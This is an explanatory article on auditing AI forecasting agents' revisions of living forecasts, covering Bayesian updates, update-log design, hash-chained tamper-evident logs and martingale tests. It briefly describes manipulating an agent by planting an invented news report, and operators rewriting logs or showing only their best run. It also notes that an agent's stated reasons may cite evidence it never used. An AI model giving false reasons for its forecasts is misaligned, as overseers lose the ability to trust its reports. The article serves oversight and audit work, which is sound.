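# Auditing how AI agents revise the forecasts they keep up to date

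## What a living forecast is and why its revisions need checking

A forecasting agent is an AI system that assigns probabilities to events whose outcome isn't known yet, such as whether a parliament will pass a budget by the end of June or whether a company will file to go public before March. Most consist of a large language model plus software (a "scaffold" or "harness") that searches the news, runs the model's commands and keeps its notes. Some agents answer a question only once, while others revise their answer over weeks or months as news comes in. A living forecast is a probability that an agent stores and revises until the outcome is known. Each dated state of the forecast is a version, and the change from one version to the next is a revision, or update.

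Suppose a forecast stood at 0.55 on Monday and stands at 0.70 on Thursday. Something may have happened that justified the change. The agent may also have changed the forecast for no reason, moved it too little because it stuck to Monday's number, or read something written to influence the forecast. An overseer would want to respond differently in each case, but can't tell from the two numbers alone which one occurred.

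### How an agent keeps a forecast up to date

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole routine in a replay of real news. Its agents started on a simulated 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions, which resolved between 1 January and 28 March 2026. A file gave each question one row, with its background, the rule for deciding the answer, the date, and the agent's latest forecast. Each simulated day, the agent could search an archive of news articles published up to that date, and it could revise or keep its forecast on any question. About 244,000 new articles entered the archive over the 88 days. When the agent had finished for the day, it called a command that moved the clock forward by a day. Once a question's date had passed, the software wrote the true answer into the file, which ended revisions to that forecast.

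The agent decided everything else, including which questions to look at and whether a piece of news mattered. In one run, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 took about 3,700 turns and used 12.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the clock, until the researchers added prompts that encouraged them to update.

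A run of that length does not fit into the text a model can take in at once, so an agent has to work partly from its own notes. Several designs keep these notes as a belief state, a stored summary of the current probability, the evidence and the open questions. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), the software discards the raw search results after each summary. Here, "belief" means the probability that an agent states or stores, and the word does not imply an inner life.

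### How good the forecasts are

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 0.50 scores 0.25 every time.

ForecastBench is one of two ongoing comparisons between AI systems and very good human forecasters. It belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and compares AI systems with a group of "superforecasters", Tetlock's name for people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it no longer found a statistically significant difference between several AI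 systems and the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. The index gives 100 to a forecaster who is always certain and always right, and 50 to one who always says fifty-fifty, so superforecasters and the best AI system are both well above chance but far from perfect. Harford illustrates a score of 68.9 with a forecaster who gives 68.9 per cent to events that all happen and 31.1 per cent to events that all fail to happen. That forecaster's Brier score would be about 0.097 on every question.

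The second comparison is FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935). The professionals had led similar contests by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. A p-value near 1 does not prove that the teams are equal. For the spring round, Metaculus's 95 per cent interval put the bots between 4.87 points behind the professionals and 2.37 points ahead. Professionals also took the top four places in the summer ranking of individuals.

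Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the parity finding. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in ForecastBench are a snapshot from July 2024, made by individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison rests on an extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The objection weakens any claim about who is ahead on ForecastBench. It does much less to weaken the expectation that people will use AI forecasts, because an agent that comes close to the best humans is also far cheaper. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He also judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans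 on traditional questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes an agent from Preseen, a company he works with, that monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans, which few clients would pay a person to do for one question.

Some of this reliance is already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities and reasons from three AI forecasting companies' systems alongside probabilities from experts and the Metaculus community.

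Neither scoreboard measures how well an agent revises. FutureEval relies mainly on head-to-head comparisons and "spot" scores, which count only the prediction that stands at one set moment, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. When Metaculus announced the summer tournament, it told bot makers that its normal FutureEval tournaments "do not require updating". A separate, smaller series, Market Pulse, does require it. A bot could therefore win FutureEval without ever changing a forecast, but a client who takes a probability from an agent in March and acts on it in May depends on the agent revising it well in between.

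### What a revision should look like

Bayes' rule gives the standard against which to judge a revision. Its handiest form uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it fails to happen:

$$\frac{P(\text{event}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{no event}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{event})}{P(\text{no event})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{event})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no event})}$$

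The first factor on the right is the prior odds, calculated from the probability before the evidence came in. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Their product is the posterior odds, which convert into the new probability.

An agent puts the chance that parliament passes the budget by 30 June at 0.40, and then the government schedules the final vote. Suppose that governments had scheduled the vote by this date in 66% of the years when the budget passed on time and in 36% of the years when it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 66/36, or 1.83. The prior odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.667, so the posterior odds are 0.667 × 1.83 = 1.22, and the posterior probability is 1.22/2.22, about 0.55.

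The size of a correct revision depends on where the forecast started. The same notice would move a forecast of 0.90 only to 0.94, so an overseer can't judge the size of a revision from the percentage points alone. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change the forecast at all, however dramatic it looks. The instructions to the agent in *AlphaBet* (2026), a system that trains forecasting agents by reinforcement learning, include the line "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update". In a human example from Good Judgment, futures prices shifted sharply after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, to imply that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

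The absence of news can also be evidence. If parliament has still not voted by 20 June, the chance of a budget by the 30th has probably fallen, even if no article has said so.

### Four explanations for one move

A revision can reflect evidence, in which case the new probability is roughly what Bayes' rule would give. Anchoring means that the forecast stays closer to an earlier number than the evidence warrants. Drift is change that no new evidence explains. In manipulation, someone shapes what the agent reads or hears in order to move its forecast. The budget forecast can go from 0.55 to 0.70 by any of these routes:

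| Explanation | What happened before the move | Where sound evidence pointed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A small opposition party promises its votes, which is about 1.9 times as likely if the budget is going to pass | 0.70 |
| Anchoring | The largest opposition party promises its votes, with a ratio of about 4.6, and the agent gives too little ground | 0.85 |
| Drift | Nothing new happens; the agent finds the old notice of the vote on a second website and counts it again | 0.55 |
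| Manipulation | Somebody with a bet on the budget posts an invented report of a deal, and the agent finds it | 0.55 |

An anchored forecast can still move, though people tend to picture one that stays put. In the table, the agent makes a sizeable move in the right direction and is still 15 points short. The 0.69 in the drift row comes from applying a ratio of 1.83 twice to a prior of 0.40.

The first three explanations all appear in the FutureSim runs, which used models from the first half of 2026. Goel and colleagues examined GPT 5.5's forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister and judged its revisions appropriate to the evidence it cited. The forecasts followed prices on the betting site Polymarket with a small lag. When the researchers started five models from the weakest model's poor first forecasts, none recovered enough to match the score for making no forecast. The researchers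 attributed this to anchoring. Agents without a memory were prone to drift. When a search returned weak or stale material, they tended to reason afresh and shift towards a plausible alternative that no evidence supported. Manipulation does not appear in these runs because nobody was trying to influence what the agents read.

The categories can overlap, and market prices are hard to classify. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI forecaster on Federal Reserve decisions, in which the system wrote in its rationale for the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A market price is good evidence because it pools what many traders know. But an agent that follows the price is also influenced by whatever moved it, which could be a trader who pushed the price to change the agent's forecast.

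### Why one revision seldom gives the answer

The likelihood ratio is a judgement. A move from 0.55 to 0.70 is correct if the evidence has a ratio of 1.91. One competent reader might give the small party's promise a ratio of 1.4, which leads to 0.63, and another might give it 2.5, which leads to 0.75. The agent's 0.70 falls between these values, as would 0.65. Because competent readers can disagree this much, only a gross error is noticeable.

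The agent doesn't normally state a likelihood ratio that an overseer could dispute, either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, that writes down a new probability and a reason for it at every step. The paper acknowledges that this process only resembles Bayesian updating, because the model produces the new belief state in the same pass as its next action, with no explicit likelihood or formal posterior. An overseer can calculate the ratio implied by the old and new probabilities, but the agent may not have weighed the evidence that way.

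Knowing the outcome of one question helps only a little in judging whether a revision was justified. Suppose the correct probability that parliament passes the budget stays at 0.55, but the agent drifts to 0.70. If the budget passes, the drift will have improved the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.09. That will happen 55 times in 100, so this baseless revision will look like an improvement more often than not. The harm appears only in the average over many such revisions, each of which worsens the expected score by 0.0225, the square of the 15-point error. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that returns to the same open question at a series of checkpoints, and notes a related limit. The outcome mainly shows whether a forecast was right, and gives little information about what the agent should have tracked or verified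 along the way.

Statistical tests of rational updating are similar. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule must, on average, become more certain in proportion to how much the forecasts move. Such a forecaster can still break the pattern on any one question, so the test needs many revisions before it can provide evidence against a forecaster.

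Manipulation is even harder to detect, because the agent's arithmetic may be correct. If a report of a deal would deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.9 coming from an honest newspaper, an agent with no reason to doubt the report should move to 0.70. The probabilities alone won't reveal that the report was forged, so the overseer has to find out where it came from. To check for drift, the overseer needs to know what evidence the agent had already read and counted before Monday. To check for anchoring, the overseer needs a fresh forecast made from the same evidence by a run that cannot see the earlier versions. If such runs keep landing near 0.85, the revision to 0.70 was probably too small.

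## What a record of revisions has to contain

Forecasting agents keep notes to help with the next step of the forecast. Three months later, an auditor (an overseer who checks the record afterwards) may need much more than those notes, starting with what the agent had read and where that material came from.

### Five versions of one forecast

Take the budget vote again, this time with a new invented history in which the agent stores five versions over several weeks:

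| Version | What happened since the last version | Probability | Odds | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First forecast | 0.40 | 0.67 | – |
| 2 | A parliamentary committee approves the budget | 0.55 | 1.22 | 1.83 |
| 3 | The agent searches and finds no news | 0.55 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 4 | Three articles announce that a small opposition party will vote in favour; all three repeat one newspaper's report | 0.70 | 2.33 | 1.91 |
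| 5 | The newspaper retracts its report | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The last column shows the new odds divided by the old odds, which is how strong the evidence must have been if the agent followed Bayes' rule.

The agent's probabilities move in sensible directions. They rise on good news, stay put when there is none, and fall when a piece of good news is retracted. But the last fall is larger than removing the retracted evidence would justify. That evidence had multiplied the odds by 1.91, taking the forecast from 0.55 to 0.70, so the agent should now divide the odds by 1.91. That gives 2.33/1.91 = 1.22, or a probability of 0.55. The agent's lower forecast of 0.50 is correct only if the retraction was itself bad news for the budget, with a likelihood ratio of 1.00/1.22 = 0.82.

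If the newspaper withdrew the story because the party's leader denied it, 0.50 is about right, since a denial is somewhat more likely if the budget is going to fail. But if the newspaper withdrew it because it couldn't confirm its source, the retraction has little bearing on the vote, and the forecast should have gone back to 0.55. The difference between 0.55 and 0.50 might also be due to time, if June was running out and no vote had taken place.

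The three articles make the revision harder to check because they all rest on one report. Suppose the agent treated them as three separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.24, for a combined ratio of about 1.91 (1.24 × 1.24 × 1.24). It should have counted the report once, with a ratio of 1.24, which would have put version 4 at 0.60. When the retraction comes, an agent that believes it has three sources might remove only the newspaper's own article, which would leave the forecast at 0.65. So 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65 could all look like reasonable responses to a retraction. An auditor can tell them apart only with a log that links version 4 to the three articles, links the articles to the one report, and includes the text of the retraction.

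### What three current designs keep

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, would give an auditor fairly complete information. It takes at most ten steps on a question. At each step, the model rewrites a short structured record with a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It writes its reason for each change in a field named "update_reasoning". In the standard version, the software adds every new record to the history, together with the search and its results, which preserves the old probabilities. The software also saves the full search results in numbered files. The forecasting model receives short snippets from them, and if it requests more from a file, a second model reads the file and returns a summary.

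With those files an auditor could rebuild the budget history almost completely, including a stated reason for each of the five numbers. The published system makes its forecast in one sitting, so a developer would have to carry the records over from one day to the next. Some moves would still be hard to explain. One published run, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, concerned whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecast stayed at 0.65 through seven steps of inconclusive searching, and then the agent submitted 0.28, an implied likelihood ratio of 0.21, with no new search result to support the change. The model had combined two earlier findings, that the site's page addresses looked like those of old, static pages and that its maps were fixed images that somebody would have to edit by hand. The name did not appear in time. An auditor who matched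 each move only to the evidence just before it would have called this drift, so a log has to let a revision refer to older evidence.

A log also needs both the model's probability and the one the client sees, because the two can differ. The system runs each question five times and combines the answers. On the WorldAtlas question the average was 0.57, and no "update_reasoning" field in any of the runs explains that number. The software also limits submitted probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, or between 0.05 and 0.95 if the agent runs out of steps.

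A second version of the same agent carries forward only the original instructions, the latest record and the newest result. In a comparison on 100 questions, with complete results for 92, it scored 75.1 on the index that ForecastBench uses, and the standard version scored 72.7. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.2 points in favour of the standard version to 4.4 points in favour of the second. This isn't enough to show that discarding the history helps, but it gives a developer who cares only about accuracy no reason to keep it.

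Proactive Belief-State Management partly does this. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes its "fold" tool, which the agent calls whenever it finishes a line of inquiry. The tool writes a belief state in four parts. Each call replaces the forecast (with its rationale) and the to-do list, and adds to the evidence and the search history. The software then discards the raw pages and search messages, and the agent starts again from the question and the belief state.

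An auditor who saw only the final belief state of the budget forecast would find the probability of 0.50, its rationale, and any notes the agent had made about the committee and the three articles. The earlier probabilities and their rationales would be missing, so the auditor couldn't calculate a likelihood ratio. The auditor also couldn't check whether the three articles all cited one newspaper, unless the agent had noted this. The evidence list is the model's own account of what it read, and models sometimes invent entries. The rubric that grades this agent in training treats a fabricated fact as a fatal error.

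None of this loss is necessary. The researchers traced how forecasts improved from the first belief state to the last, so they must have saved the states in between. The fold tool exists to keep the model's working text short, and a developer can copy everything to disk before the software clears it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a record each time software compresses an agent's context. The record would list which identifiers and standing constraints survived and which dropped out, and would include a pointer to the full transcript with a fingerprint of its contents. Saving the text also takes little storage. In the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the text from one search step averaged 7,571 characters, so ten steps in each of five runs come to less than half a megabyte, although the full pages would take more.

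Wei and colleagues built an agent called Milkyway. After each checkpoint, its software writes a note in a fixed format that records the prediction, the reasons for and against it, how the agent found or verified its evidence, and its unresolved concerns. From the second checkpoint on, a language model compares the notes and turns the differences into short rules for the next run, such as which source to try first. The next run receives the rules but not the notes. The software rejects any rule that contains a predicted answer, raw evidence or a fact specific to one checkpoint.

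Notes with identical fields are easy to compare. Because the forecasting run has no access to the earlier predictions, each version is nearly a fresh forecast, apart from what the rules carry over. The drawback for an auditor is that the agent never weighs new evidence against the old number. In the budget example, one note would contain reasons for 0.70 and another would contain reasons for 0.50, but neither would contain a reason for the change.

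An agent's rules can also affect its forecasts as much as the news does. One question asked for Hebei province's share of inbound travel on 5 May 2026, as measured by the Chinese company Baidu. Milkyway, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, first answered 35.2 per cent and a day later 5.46 per cent. The true figure was 4.48. Wei and colleagues attribute the first answer to the agent reading a different statistic from the one in the question. Between the two runs, the editor had added a rule that capped the agent's confidence until it found the official figure. A later rule directed it to Baidu's own page, after which its answers stayed near 5.2. Answers in comparison runs without rules swung between almost zero and about 27 per cent. An auditor who had only the predictions and the news would find no event to explain the thirty-point fall.

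### The fields of an update log

These gaps suggest what a log should hold. Here is how the entry for version 4 of the budget forecast might look:

| Field | Entry for version 4 | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new probability | 0.55 and 0.70, as the model wrote them and as the client saw them | The size of the move and its implied likelihood ratio |
| Time | When the agent searched and when it revised | Whether the evidence came before the move |
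| Model, prompt and rules | The exact version of each | Whether a change of software moved the forecast |
| Evidence counted | Three articles, each with its address, publication date, retrieval date and original source | Double counting, and which versions a retraction affects |
| Evidence read but not used | An interview in which the party's deputy leader attacks the budget | Whether the agent passed over contrary evidence |
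| Stated reason | "Opposition party will support the budget", with links to the evidence, old or new | Whether the reason fits what the agent had read |
| Saved context | Everything the model had in front of it, with its settings | What the model does when somebody runs the step again |

Version 3 needs an entry too, even though the probability didn't change. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether the agent looked and found nothing or didn't look.

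The record needs a saved copy of each article as well as two dates, because websites change pages without changing the date at the top. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster's developer had this problem when testing the agent on past questions, where a page edited later could reveal the answer. Even after date filters and a check by a language model, a second model flagged about 1.5 per cent of the search results shown to the agent because they contained information from after the forecast date. He could run that audit because the software had saved the results. Statistical agencies also revise past figures, so a log that records only "unemployment in March" doesn't show which figure the agent saw.

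Some fields in a record of revisions deserve more trust than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, classifies records by how they were produced. The software itself logs "instrumented" records, such as the agent opening an article at 9.14, and anyone can reproduce them from the log. "Declared" records are the agent's own statements, such as that the article was its reason for moving to 0.70. The survey ranks these as the weakest, since a model may cite a passage that it never used. "Inferred" records, which a person or another model adds afterwards, rank between the two.

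The software that keeps a forecast log should fill in as much of it as it can. The list of pages read but not used shouldn't depend on the agent's memory, since the software can subtract the pages the agent cited from the pages it opened. The original source of an article is harder to record because no software event shows that three articles repeat one report. Somebody has to compare the texts and record a judgement, along with who or what made it.

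Wang and colleagues also argue that finer logging can't show whether a piece of evidence changed the agent's behaviour, because that depends on what the agent would have done without it. Finding out takes a re-run with the evidence removed, or some similar intervention. They advise logging step by step and putting the remaining effort into making replay possible and judging carefully whether evidence supports a claim. This is the main argument for saving the whole context. An auditor could restore the context of version 4, delete the newspaper's report and its copies, and run the step several times, since one run can differ from the next by chance. If the answers still cluster near 0.70, the report did not move the forecast, whatever the reason field contains. The saved context has to include the search results, because the same search will return different pages a month later. Companies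 also retire their models, after which an auditor can still read the context but can't run it on the model that made the forecast.

When the newspaper retracts its report, the software should leave the old entries unchanged. Wang and colleagues define a relation for such cases, "invalidate", which marks a stored record as unusable without removing it. A new log entry would mark the report as withdrawn, and the links would lead from there to the three articles and then to version 4. An agent or an auditor could then work out what the forecast would have been without those articles.

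Existing tools provide only part of this. General logging tools for agents record model outputs, tool calls and their timing. According to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, general-purpose memory and compression methods don't explicitly track probability updates or competing hypotheses, so developers have to add the central column of a forecast log themselves. All the memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed at least partly supported writing and retrieving memories, but none fully supported handling conflicts between memories or verifying them against evidence.

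Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reached a similar conclusion from 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or repairing what the agent has stored. They ask of each stored item, among other things, which source and transformation produced it (its provenance) and whether anyone can roll back the decisions it affected (its recoverability). The budget forecast needs both at version 5. They also warn that a condensed summary can do well on tests of recall and still lose the exact date or identifier that a later step needs. A note that reads "several outlets report opposition support" would be an example.

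An agent doesn't have to read its own log, so how much to show it is a separate decision from how much to save.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

Whoever runs a forecasting agent has a motive to alter the log afterwards. Once the budget has passed, a version 5 forecast of 0.80 would look much better than one of 0.50. Wang and colleagues compared logging and provenance systems and found that the systems' descriptions reported no protection against later changes. A developer debugging his own system can do without that protection, but an outside auditor would have to take the operator's word that the log had not been changed.

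Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a simple remedy and provide a small Python library that implements it. The log is a text file with one entry per line, and the software only ever adds lines at the end, which makes it "append-only". Each entry also carries a hash, a short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same one. For the budget forecast the procedure would run as follows:

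1. The software joins the entry for version 1 to a fixed starting value, the word "GENESIS", computes the hash of the two together, and stores it with the entry.
2. It joins the entry for version 2 to the hash from version 1, and stores the hash of that combination with version 2.
3. It continues in the same way, so that the hash stored with version 5 depends on every entry before it.
4. To check the log, an auditor starts from "GENESIS", recomputes each hash in turn, and compares it with the stored one. The first mismatch shows where the trouble begins.

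In symbols, with $h_0$ as the starting value and $e_i$ as the entry for version $i$:

$$h_i=\text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1},\,e_i)$$

Suppose the operator changes version 2 from 0.55 to 0.65. The stored hash no longer matches the entry, so the check fails at version 2. If the operator also replaces that hash, the check fails at version 3, because the software computed version 3's hash from the old one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, also numbers the entries, and its checker distinguishes a missing number from an altered entry or a broken link.

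An operator who changes an entry can also recompute all the later hashes, which takes a fraction of a second for a log of this size, and the false log will pass every check. *aiAuthZ* points out that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere. Detecting that entries have been cut off the end also takes outside evidence. A chain that stops at version 4 is still valid, so the auditor needs something outside the log to show that version 5 existed, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log.

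So the operator has to deposit the latest hash somewhere it doesn't control at regular intervals. *aiAuthZ* suggests a public log or a storage service that doesn't allow files to be overwritten. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. The deposit reveals nothing about the forecast, because nobody can recover the text from a hash. The operator can still rewrite entries made since the last deposit, so a hash deposited after the vote can't show that version 5 gave 0.50 before the vote.

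Logging adds little overhead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a thousand events would add half a megabyte. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but, as *Agent Flight Recorder* notes, does not prescribe cryptographic protection for the records.

Saved contexts may contain a client's confidential documents, which the operator may have to delete. In *aiAuthZ* the chain covers only fingerprints of the contents, so the operator can delete an old text and the chain still passes its check. But nobody can then re-run the step that used that text, and Wang and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can remove exactly the material a verifier would want to check.

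Even a perfectly protected log proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the operator deposited the hash, not that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If the agent gave a false reason for moving to 0.70, or the newspaper's report was invented, the chain preserves the falsehood exactly as it was recorded. An operator could also run five agents on the budget question, keep a flawless log for each, and show the auditor only the one that turned out best. Nothing in that log would reveal the other four. An auditor can guard against this by asking the operator to deposit a list of every agent and every question at the start, before anybody knows which forecasts will look good.

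## Tests that need only the sequence of probabilities

An auditor may get only the probabilities and their dates if the saved articles are confidential or the operator didn't keep them. Some checks are still possible. Whatever the subject or the evidence, a rational forecaster's past forecasts can't be used to predict which way the next one will move on average.

### Why nobody should be able to predict a revision

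Suppose that when the budget forecast stood at 0.55, the small opposition party was due to announce its decision the next day. The agent thought the party was equally likely to promise or refuse its votes. A promise would raise the forecast to 0.70, and a refusal would lower it to 0.40. The average of the two is 0.55, the same as the forecast before the announcement.

Bayes' rule guarantees this match. Let $Y$ be 1 if the budget passes and 0 if it doesn't, and let $I_t$ be everything the agent knows at time $t$. A probability is the expected value of $Y$, so the forecast is $p_t=E[Y\mid I_t]$. The law of total expectation states that if you average tomorrow's expectation over everything you might learn by then, you get today's expectation back:

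$$E[p_{t+1}\mid I_t]=E\big[E[Y\mid I_{t+1}]\mid I_t\big]=E[Y\mid I_t]=p_t$$

The martingale property means that an agent's expected next probability equals its present one. It assumes the agent still has its old information when new information arrives.

Now suppose a refusal would lower the forecast only to 0.50. The agent could then calculate today that tomorrow's forecast will average 0.60. It already has the information that leads it to expect the higher number, so its forecast should be 0.60 today. A predictable revision is a mistake because it means the agent left available information out of its current forecast.

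The rule covers only the average move, and the most likely move can be predictable. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that good forecasts on questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" often fall steadily, from 10 per cent to 9 to 8. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening within ten days, with the same risk each day. After one quiet day, which is 99 per cent likely, the forecast should be about 9.0 per cent. If the event happens that day, the forecast jumps to 100 per cent, so the average is still 10 per cent. An auditor who looks only at open questions sees the small falls but none of the jumps, and may wrongly conclude that the agent's forecasts drift downwards on average. The sample therefore has to include resolved questions, with the outcome (1 or 0) added as the final version of the forecast.

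Economists have for decades tested whether a forecast's revisions correlate with each other, which they shouldn't if nobody can predict the next revision. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. A forecaster who had just raised a figure tended to raise it again, which is what happens when people absorb news too slowly. Probability forecasts don't always show this pattern. A LessWrong post, *is metaculus slow to update*, looked at about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus and found that daily changes in the crowd's forecast tended to be followed by changes in the opposite direction.

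### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a single number for language models. They plot each change in belief against the belief before it and fit a straight line:

$$p_{\text{posterior}}-p_{\text{prior}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,p_{\text{prior}}+\varepsilon$$

The score is the slope, $\beta_1$. A rational forecaster's slope is zero on average, since the expected change is zero whatever the starting probability. A positive slope usually means high forecasts rise and low forecasts fall, so beliefs move further in the direction they already lean. The researchers call this "belief entrenchment". A negative slope means high forecasts tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they would if the agent had overreacted to earlier news and was now correcting.

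The intercept, $\beta_0$, also matters, because an agent that raised every forecast by three points a week would break the rule even though its slope would be zero.

The study tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against them), and predicted from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a machine learning conference would accept it. Each model either reasoned step by step ("chain of thought") or debated a copy of itself. It had no system prompt, a prompt to be critical of its own opinion, or a prompt to argue only for what it already believed. A judge model, normally GPT-4o, then read the reasoning and put a probability on each step.

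The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on ChangeMyView. With a slope of 0.037, a forecast that starts at 0.90 rises, on average, 1.5 percentage points more after one step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.50. This effect is small, but it can build up over several steps. If the fitted line crosses zero at 0.50, ten steps would carry a forecast of 0.60 to about 0.64 without any new evidence.

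The forecasting average also includes the runs in which the models were told to be one-sided. Averaging the published scores by prompt gives 0.031 with no system prompt, 0.018 with the critical one and 0.062 with the one-sided one. This supports the measure, since deliberate bias should raise the score. The measure worked less well in paper review, where all three negative chain-of-thought scores came from the one-sided prompt. Debate seems to have removed the effect in forecasting, since 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

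He and colleagues also found that settings with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. For chain-of-thought forecasting, a slope of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 went with one above it. Always answering 0.50 gives a score of 0.25, so these models were either barely better than that or worse. The same relationship may not hold among today's much stronger forecasters. He and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the link in paper review.

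The way the study measured beliefs is a bigger worry. The judge, GPT-4o, received all the reasoning steps at once and filled in a probability for each, with instructions to consider only the steps up to that point and to give its own assessment as an outside observer. Its numbers therefore measure how convincing GPT-4o found the reasoning so far, which may differ from what the model under test would have answered. If later steps influenced the judge's earlier numbers, those numbers would already lean towards the conclusion, and the slope would be positive even without entrenchment. Other judges, including two people, agreed well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88), but they did the task the same way, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. An auditor of a living forecast can avoid the problem because the agent states its own probabilities.

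The experiment also tested only internal reasoning. The models didn't search for news or receive any between steps, which the paper leaves to future work. The models are also old. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, was markedly less prone to entrenchment than the others, and most leading models now have training of that kind. So 0.037 isn't a usable estimate for an agent that follows the news in late 2026, though the method carries over better.

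### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much a forecast moves with how much more certain it becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.50 and zero for a forecast of 0 or 1. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the old probability and $q$ the new one. Subtract the fall in uncertainty from the squared change and multiply out:

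$$(q-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-q(1-q)\big]=(2p-1)(p-q)$$

By the martingale property, the expected value of $q$ is $p$, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The same is true of every later revision, and therefore of their sum.

The party's announcement moves the forecast from 0.55 to 0.70 or 0.40, and the squared change is 0.0225 either way. Uncertainty starts at 0.2475 and ends at 0.21 or 0.24, with an average of 0.225, so on average it also falls by 0.0225.

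No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected movement over a forecast's whole life, including the final jump to 0 or 1, equals its initial uncertainty. For a forecast that begins at 0.40, this is 0.24, whether the news arrives in one big story or a hundred small ones.

Here is the test applied to the five versions of the budget forecast:

| Revision | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
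|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.0225 | −0.0075 | 0.030 |
| 0.55 to 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.0225 | 0.0375 | −0.015 |
| 0.70 to 0.50 | 0.0400 | −0.0400 | 0.080 |
| Total | 0.085 | −0.010 | 0.095 |

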